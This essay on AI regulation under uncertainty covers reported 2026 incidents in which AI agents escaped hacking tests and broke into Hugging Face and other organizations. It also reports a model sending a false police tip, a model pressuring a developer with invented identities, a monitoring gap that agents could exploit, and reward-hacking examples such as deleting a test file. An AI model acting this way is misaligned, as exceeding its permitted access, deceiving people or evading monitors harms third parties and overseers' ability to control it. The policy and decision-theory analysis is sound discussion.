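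Companies can tighten or loosen their own safety rules in a day, without waiting for a legislature. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, since a careful company that pauses alone may give the lead to a careless one. But if so, competition limits what any company can promise by itself. A law that required only what companies already do would therefore have some value, because it would keep them from dropping those practices when a rival caught up.

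AI companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may forbid that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new rules.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging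 Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the peak, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from the company's own account. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, but the people on call decided the test could continue. The agents went on to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

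Other laboratories then disclosed incidents too. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). It later found a fourth case (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August. In October, OpenAI disclosed seven more incidents, including one in which a model spent someone else's test cryptocurrency (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission*, 2026).

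The public often waited months to learn of an incident:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer's role became public | Delay | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Peak 11–13 July | 21 July | 8 days | OpenAI, after Hugging Face reported an intrusion |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months | Google, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal* |
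| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health-statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 14 weeks | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's Claude sends a false tip about a murder to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 12 weeks | Anthropic |

Most of these incidents did little damage. The Australian portal held aggregate figures and no personal information, and the false tip went into a spam folder without reaching detectives. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mainly that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. In October, thezvi thought the wider run of AI-related hacks had caused no major damage because well-meaning testers were behind most of the important ones. He considered this lucky and did not expect it to last.

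Nobody knows the true number of incidents. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The article cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Those totals came from a review that OpenAI began after July, so they depend partly on how thoroughly it searched, and a company that never reviewed its records would have nothing to report.

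### How the companies responded

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. The company had admitted responsibility for the break-in four weeks earlier. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

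In September a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and had teams of agents attack its defenses so it could repair the flaws they found. On 28 September it also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. The model was better at completing tasks, but it sometimes acted without authorization. A delay like this is better evidence of restraint than a published promise, because it costs a company revenue and gives competitors time.

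OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, published a review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

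The companies also decide how much outsiders may examine. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their inquiry left out the weeks when staff missed the warnings. In November OpenAI opened a pilot program that gives four outside groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The program gives outsiders much more access than they had before, though OpenAI could presumably end it at any time.

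### The White House Accord and the lawsuits

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The signers specifically agreed to stop their models from hacking into systems.

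The Accord created no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor and sets no testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can pick its own examiner and help decide what the examiner looks for. The vice president praised this approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology.

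The accord's text leaves more room for legislation than the ceremony suggested. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). In October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the beginning of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The incoming Democratic majorities in Congress can also investigate without a new law, and Lau and colleagues report that future committee chairs have promised wide-ranging oversight of AI companies.

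On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under the state's general laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

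The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. But the demand for new testing practices matters more, because if it succeeds, a judge will set safety rules for a laboratory without an AI statute to work from. Chisholm and others who want to rely on existing law might welcome that. Frazier worried about state judges deciding what counts as a reasonable precaution, which they may end up doing anyway.

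Bonta also claims that OpenAI's safety assurances deceived the public. If he wins on that point, voluntary promises will carry some legal force, since a company that breaks one could face a deception suit. A win would also give companies a reason to promise less.

### Two readings of the same record

Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, which advocates new rules, sees the incidents as evidence that self-restraint is too weak. At an event in August, he said that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting and government powers to investigate (LawAI, 2026). The delays in the table and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge support his view. So does Anthropic's decision not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for voluntary testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model.

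Opponents of new laws can argue that self-correction worked during the same months. OpenAI stopped training twice within about ten weeks of the break-in and held back a product it could have sold, while Congress introduced bills but passed none. The companies also understood their own systems well enough to repair them, which legislators could not have done.

The second reading is right about speed but covers only what happened after each failure. Repairing a system afterward is tolerable when the damage is a few stolen files, but it would be no use after a catastrophe that killed millions. The companies also changed course while the press, state prosecutors and members of Congress were watching, so the record doesn't show how they would behave if they had no reason to expect regulation. The incidents make a stronger case for reporting requirements and outside verification than for licensing,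 because the clearest failures were in noticing problems and telling people about them.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because nobody knows which incidents a particular law would have prevented. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the Hugging Face break-in, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for it. As drafted, the bill would probably not have applied to that break-in, because it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

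A legal duty to report incidents promptly would not have made OpenAI's admission come much sooner, because the company went public a day after it found the evidence. The same duty might have revealed the Australian breach sooner, depending on when OpenAI learned of it. If the law had also covered near misses, staff might have had to report the June alert before the attack. But the break-in happened even though California's disclosure law was already in force that summer.

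A testing requirement could have added to the risk, because several of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. Irregular, a startup that runs such tests for AI companies, ran the ones that went wrong at Google and Meta. The British government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model invented false identities to pressure a real software developer to accept harmful code. A law that required more testing would also have needed rules for containing the tests.

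An audit might have caught the weak monitoring at OpenAI, since METR and Redwood found similar weaknesses when they looked. But researchers would need to compare similar laboratories with and without audits to learn whether audits reduce break-ins, and the leading American developers all work under much the same law. Counting incidents before and after a new law wouldn't settle the question either, because the law could prevent some attacks and still raise the count by making companies search harder and report more.

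## Acting on risks nobody can quantify

Governments can count how often AI agents break out of tests, but nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction from past cases, because there are none. People who want laws to prevent extinction are therefore asking governments to act on a risk that nobody can measure. Their critics ask why a government should restrict anyone based on a guess.

### The dispute over extinction estimates

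The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that objection in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that forecasters have few ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an enormous asteroid strike, which nobody has observed, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases and no reliable theory, so they have only their own judgment to rely on.

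Those judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in methods that improve forecasts, tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero. The organizers reported that few people changed their minds.

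Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only about 1% of events, and only slightly, so the better forecaster's advantage is around 0.0001 points per forecast. Each would have to make something like a hundred million forecasts before anyone could distinguish that advantage from luck.

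This calculation assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, common and rare. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts would usually be enough to tell them apart. Researchers could then detect a tendency to overestimate the chances of rare events. But they wouldn't know whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on that point. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI might end the world are more likely to study the question.

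They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. He devised the Lawfare thought experiment about scientists who can't quantify a danger. He notes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. He also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. But the share fell below half when the survey worded the question differently, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that the researchers who chose to answer may not be typical.

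Tokson also replies that forecasters have precedents if they divide the question into parts. They can estimate the chance that someone builds AI more capable than people, the chance that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, and the chance that it then wipes humanity out, and multiply the three. For the last part, he suggests looking at what humans have done to less capable species, which now go extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

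Dividing the question into parts makes an estimate easier to criticize, but it doesn't make the answer much more precise. Someone who judges the three chances to be 80%, 50% and 50% gets a 20% risk of extinction, while someone who judges them to be 40%, 10% and 5% gets 0.2%. Their estimates of the three chances differ by factors of two, five and ten, which multiply to a hundredfold difference in the risk.

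The evidence is best for the middle part. *Systemic Regulation of AI* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes a software-repair program that was supposed to make its output match a test file and did so by deleting the file. A Tetris program rewarded for playing as long as possible learned to pause the game forever. The article concedes that there was little evidence at the time of AI systems seeking power. The break-ins of 2026 add to the evidence that systems exceed their instructions, though a break-in falls far short of an attempt to take control.

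In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that misreads its instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The Hugging Face attack weakens that argument because OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, without anyone having to trust them with anything outside it.

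Tokson's opponents ask for policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. Tokson presents them as wanting policymakers to ignore catastrophic risk, which isn't quite their position. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asked how they could be so confident about the effect of restrictions if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether a policy shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

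Their 2025 essay partly deals with this. They say that policies may backfire, so governments should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their examples include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and disclosure by developers. They also recommend cautiously promoting open models, which anyone can download and run, but this doesn't meet their own standard because, as they admit, it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

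In May 2026 they wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is too unusual for ordinary policy. They accept that a government may sometimes restrict a technology before it has done harm, but they ask for a stronger justification when it does. They would rather fund defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic biology and finding software flaws in hospitals and power grids. They argue that restrictions gain little time because rivals can match the most capable models within months. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, still counts the 2024 essay among their foundational ones. Tokson doesn't seem to have answered in public.

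The two sides would probably agree on a transparency law. Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with people who expect AI to advance much faster than he does, and the article supports disclosure and independent audits. The two sides would disagree about licensing, which Arbel recommends in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, along with official review before release.

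### When the number matters

Economists usually compare uncertain choices by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and pick the option with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this method can't work if it requires an exact probability of extinction, but a rough estimate is often enough.

Suppose a law would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. There are about 8 billion people alive, so at a 3% risk the law saves 24 million lives on average, and at 0.38% it saves about 3 million. The law also does some harm, perhaps by delaying medicines. Dividing that harm by 800 million, a tenth of the population, gives the risk at which the law breaks even:

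| Harm done by the law | It breaks even if the risk of extinction is |
|---|---|
| Equal to 1,000 deaths | 1 in 800,000 |
| Equal to 100,000 deaths | 1 in 8,000 |
| Equal to 10 million deaths | 1 in 80, or 1.25% |

The median expert would pass all three laws, and the median superforecaster would reject only the most harmful one. Someone who thought both groups had overstated the risk a thousandfold would still pass the least harmful law. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis to regulators who know only the range in which a figure lies.

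The weakest assumption is that the law cuts the risk by a tenth. Frazier's worry about the RAISE Act applies here too, since no estimate of the danger can justify a law as likely to backfire as to work. So supporters of a costly law have more to gain from evidence that it would work than from another survey about extinction.

### Precaution and the worst case

Supporters of precaution try to justify action without calculating the risk. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers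 still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

The word "obliges" goes well beyond the principle as they first state it, which is that uncertainty is a bad excuse for delay. A government may still have a good reason to delay, such as the cost of the measure or doubts that it would work. Most critics of AI bills could accept that first version of the principle and still oppose the bills.

Sunstein objects to the stronger version of the precautionary principle, which tells governments to prevent serious risks whenever they are possible. He argues that regulation can cause serious harm too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Broughel endorses this objection in *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, precautionary rules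 delayed it by as much as ten years, and children went without it in the meantime.

Tokson has in mind a more exact rule, maximin, under which people pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with a choice the philosopher Stephen Gardiner devised. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of a bullet was one in ten million might take the first option, but someone who had no idea of the chance would be wise to take the second.

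Economists call that situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks people can measure from those they can't. Tokson believes AI is a clear case of it and that maximin therefore favors regulation. A table with invented scores, in which higher is better, shows how:

| | AI is safe without the rules | AI is disastrous without the rules | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
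| Strict rules | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| No new rules | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The rules lower the score by 30 points if AI would have been safe anyway, because they hold back useful products, and raise it by 40 if it wouldn't. Under maximin, the rules are the better choice even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion, because the worst outcome scores 40 with them and 0 without them. The rules have the higher expected value only if that chance is above 43%. This threshold depends heavily on how bad the disaster is, and falls to about 0.3% if the disaster scores −10,000 instead of 0.

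But the table leaves out the ways in which rules could themselves end in disaster. A government might use its new powers over AI to make its own rule permanent, or the rules might hold back careful developers while a reckless rival took the lead. Either possibility needs another column:

| | AI is safe without the rules | AI is disastrous without the rules | The rules lead to disaster | Worst outcome |
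|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 70 | 40 | −10 | −10 |
| No new rules | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Under maximin, the rules are now the worse choice. If the new disaster scored 10 instead of −10, they would be the better choice again. The decision depends on whether lasting tyranny is slightly better or slightly worse than extinction, not on how likely either is.

People disagree about that ranking. In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), one reader wrote that extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Another, Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, thinks advanced AI itself makes such a state more likely, and supports a pause partly for that reason. If he is right, the row without rules must also include tyranny as a possible outcome. Both rows then have the same worst outcome, so we can't use maximin to choose between them.

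Nobody can be sure that the table is complete, either. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that rules written to manage known risks can't prevent harms nobody foresaw, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Maximin has the same limit because it compares only the disasters someone thought to list.

Maximin also doesn't support Tokson's claim that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. A law that cuts the chance of extinction from 3% to 2% leaves the worst outcome unchanged, so maximin, strictly applied, provides no reason to pass it. Maximin can favor only a law that rules the catastrophe out or makes it less severe, and few supporters of the bills now before Congress would claim that those bills do either. Reducing the chance of catastrophe is an excellent reason to pass a law, but that reason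 depends on expected value.

Sunstein defends maximin when three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people give up little they care about by playing safe, and the risky option could end in something they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Sunstein thinks maximin is quite rational under those conditions, but he worries that it becomes trivial, since hardly anyone needs a decision rule to know they should spend a dollar to avoid a catastrophe.

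For AI, the hard condition to meet is that maximin gives up little. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A ban on superintelligence would mean that sacrifice. A disclosure rule would give up little, but it wouldn't eliminate a worst case. Earlier uses of maximin also give some reason for caution. Its defenders once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

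### Pascal's mugging

Expected value has the opposite weakness to maximin, because a large enough loss can dominate the calculation however small its probability. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a slight chance of eternal happiness made belief in God the best bet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adapted this argument into a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet, and whenever Pascal doubts him, he raises the reward until the expected value favors paying.

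Broughel thinks some advocates of AI regulation argue like the mugger. If extinction is bad enough, almost any sacrifice seems justified to make it slightly less likely, and the debate about which policy is best never takes place. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about people who include everyone who might ever be born among the losses from extinction. Counting them makes the loss so large that preventing it should always be everyone's first priority.

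The Pascal's mugging objection is fair when the probability is minute. But the superforecasters' median estimate is 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, and people buy fire insurance against smaller risks. To dismiss the danger on these grounds, a critic has to claim that the true probability is far lower, which is also an estimate of something nobody can measure. Nor does the break-even table depend on future generations, since it counts only people alive now.

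Broughel wants governments to ask for empirical evidence that a problem exists and proof that the remedy will work. Demanding proof is a good defense against unsupported claims of enormous harm, but a government could hardly provide it for the first catastrophe of its kind. Broughel partly concedes this, writing that waiting for risks to emerge may not work for existential ones, although he presumes that there would be early signs. He also accepts strict controls where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and mentions software that would give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens.

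He still wants the default to be resilience, by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with harm when it comes. He supports this with eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Resilience is the better approach in four of them, and either resilience or prevention might be better in the other four. But in the first four, prevention is either impossible or unnecessary, so they don't help a legislator decide what to do when the danger is real and a law could reduce it. Counting scenarios also ignores how likely each one is, as maximin does.

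### Surgery on a dying patient

Some people defend regulation even though they expect most of it to go wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI partly because he feared that big companies would escape the rules they most needed, made this argument in response to an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok. Kokotajlo thought Tabarrok was telling supporters of regulation what they already knew. As he described their view, regulation "often sucks or misfires" but is still worth attempting because a world without it is in even greater danger.

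Kokotajlo claims that regulated worlds do better on average than unregulated ones, even counting those in which regulation fails. His argument resembles the politician's syllogism ("We must do something; this is something; therefore we must do this"), but unlike the syllogism, it compares acting with not acting. He likens regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. People don't conclude that surgeons should never operate just because operations sometimes kill patients.

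Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, said he was generally against arguments of this form. He quoted Scott Garrabrant: "If you think everything is doomed, you should try not to mess anything up." If the pessimist is right, humanity is probably doomed whatever anyone does. The best hope is that the pessimist is wrong, in which case drastic action could ruin a world that was going to be fine. Ngo thought the regulation the most pessimistic people wanted had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

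Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the world is nearly doomed and a 10% chance that it is fairly safe. If a drastic law would add 20 percentage points to the risk in the safe world, it would add 2 points to the overall risk. To make up for that, the law would have to cut the risk in the doomed world by more than about 2.2 points. Someone who thinks doom is too certain for any law to achieve even that should take Garrabrant's advice. Kokotajlo expects good laws to achieve far more, so the advice doesn't follow for him.

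In the surgery comparison, an operation is worth a great risk if the patient is dying and the operation often works. It is a bad idea if the patient will die regardless, and a worse one if the diagnosis is wrong. Pessimism about AI supports the claim that the patient is very sick, but it is not evidence that the operation works.

When Ngo objected, Kokotajlo asked him which proposals he had in mind. Kokotajlo said he didn't want more AI regulation in general. He recalled raising regulatory capture with Ngo many times, and thought he had even called it the most likely outcome. His minimum proposal was to require companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do and why they believed those systems were safe. His maximum was a single AGI project under the United Nations, with member countries voting on each major training run. Ngo's fears are a strong objection to the UN project,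 which would concentrate control over the technology in one place, but a very weak objection to the reporting requirement, which would make a secret project harder to run.

### Barnett's mortality test

In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett proposed a way to measure the harm of delay. About 0.7% of the world's people died each year before the pandemic, or around 56 million out of 8 billion. If advanced AI would have saved them, a one-year pause means that many more deaths. So a pause benefits people now alive only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

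Barnett found it plausible that a pause would meet that threshold, but he doubted it. He put the risk of catastrophe not much above 10%, so a policy would have to eliminate nearly all of it to cut it by at least ten points. Kokotajlo accepted 0.7% as the threshold for people who care mainly about those now alive, but he guessed that a year's pause right around when AGI arrives would improve the odds by at least ten points.

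He also guessed that a one-year pause would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year one. On his figures, a ten-year pause would cut the risk by about 20 points, against a loss of about 7, so it would pass the test. If the first year cut the risk by only 1 point, a one-year pause would still just pass, but a ten-year pause would fail because it would cut the risk by 2 points against a loss of 7. Two people could therefore agree on a short pause and disagree about a long one. Neither Barnett nor Kokotajlo offered evidence for the size of the effect.

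The test makes the very strong assumption that AI would otherwise have prevented all of those deaths. It would have to cure nearly every disease, stop people dying of old age, and reach the poorest countries as well as the richest. Even if AI saved few lives at first, that wouldn't help Barnett's opponents, because a pause would delay the whole schedule, and the deaths it caused would come later. The share of deaths that AI could ever prevent matters more. If it is a tenth, the bar drops from 0.7 to 0.07 points. The bar also drops slightly because AI saves nobody if it goes wrong. A 10% chance of that lowers it from 0.7 to 0.63 points.

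The calculation leaves out future generations, who have much more to lose from extinction than from a year's delay. Barnett left them out deliberately, because he gives substantial weight to people alive today and doesn't want to sacrifice his family and friends for a slightly better chance that the species survives. He also thought AI systems with goals of their own would probably matter morally, so he saw extinction as a less complete loss than most people do.

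Few of the bills now under discussion would delay AI by a year. If AI would prevent every death, a disclosure law that delayed it by one day would lead to about 150,000 deaths. Even then, the law would be worth passing if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.002 percentage points, or about 1 in 50,000. A licensing system that added two months to the development of each new model would have to reduce the risk by more, particularly if the delays accumulated.

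## What waiting teaches, and what it costs

Barnett and Kokotajlo could only guess how much a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The reduction depends partly on what people would learn during the pause and whether they could still act on it afterward.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily, but they know too little about its effects to choose the right changes. By the time they know enough, companies have invested heavily and customers depend on the product, so any change is slow and expensive.

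In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) cites research showing that military needs, more than safety or efficiency, drove the choice of nuclear reactor technology. Gans worries that AI companies, like the nuclear industry, are concentrating on a few designs. If those designs turn out to be harmful, regulators may find that nobody has developed a safer one.

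There may also be little time to steer AI early. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that by the time people properly understand what AI systems can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because governments have sometimes controlled mature technologies. They took lead out of gasoline decades after drivers and refiners had come to rely on it. But millions of children breathed in lead in the meantime, and late control would not help if the first serious harm from AI were a catastrophe.

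### Option value

In 1974 two papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed how economists should treat decisions that nobody can undo. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. It can't get the valley back once it builds the dam, but if it waits, it can still build next year. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because the government may learn something in the meantime that changes its mind. An irreversible project can still be worth doing, but its benefits have to be large enough to outweigh the lost option value as well.

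The argument seems to favor holding back AI, since a company can't recall every copy of a model it has published, but it also applies to laws, which can be hard to undo. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies it to AI bills. He accepts that technology is moving faster than the law, but thinks legislators should often let the gap widen and see where problems arise, because writing new rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong.

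Both sides can appeal to option value, but one would delay the technology and the other would delay the law. When a government holds back a technology, people go without it while they learn about it. If legislators hold back a law instead, companies continue to release the technology, and people learn from what happens. Rinehart's advice keeps the choice of law open but may close off some choices about AI.

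Which kind of waiting is better depends on which mistake would be harder to correct. A disclosure rule would do little lasting damage if the legislature later repealed it. A licensing law might drive small developers out of business, and they might not return after its repeal. A dangerous model that anyone can download would remain available whatever the legislature did next.

### A two-period example

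Suppose a new technology has a 5% chance of being bad. If it is good, it brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is bad, it brings no benefit and causes a single irreversible loss of 100.

Deploying the technology now is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14 on average. If the government waits one period and learns for certain whether the technology is good, it deploys only if it is, which gives an average of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If it waits, learns nothing and then deploys, the average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

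The perfect answer is worth 5 (9.5 minus 4.5) because it removes a 5% chance of losing 100. But waiting for it gives up the first period's benefit, which averages 9.5, so the government should deploy now.

If *p* is the chance that the technology is bad, waiting for a perfect answer is better when the expected loss avoided, 100*p*, is greater than the expected benefit given up, 10(1 − *p*). This is true when *p* is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

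| | 5% chance of harm | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 14 | 8 | −4 |
| Wait for a perfect answer | 9.5 | 9 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 4.5 | −1 | −12 |

Option value makes waiting the better choice in the middle column. At 10%, deploying now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9, but someone who asked only whether the benefits of deploying exceed the harms would approve it.

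The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting for a perfect answer is better whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%. If the loss is 10,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, which is below the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction.

Waiting rarely gives a perfect answer, though. Suppose that waiting one period exposes only half of all bad technologies. If the loss is still 100, waiting is never the best choice. Deploying now is better if the chance of harm is below 1 in 6, and the technology isn't worth deploying at all if the chance is higher. Weak evidence is more useful when a technology lasts longer, because a delay of one period gives up a smaller share of the benefits. For a technology that would be useful for ten periods, waiting could be worthwhile even if it exposed only slightly more than a tenth of bad technologies.

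### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this choice in more detail. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw, which would appear at a random date and cause damage in every industry using the technology. Some of those industries would be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, may be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that students learn less with them.

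In their model, people learn because time passes, and they learn equally fast however few industries use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. An industry should switch once its extra output is worth more than the expected loss, which depends on how likely a disaster is in the near future, how likely the industry is to be stuck, and how much damage it would suffer. Industries that could do the least damage should therefore switch first.

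Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance of disaster. If there is going to be a disaster, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be stuck with it, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The new one should take about 40 years to spread to the whole economy if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

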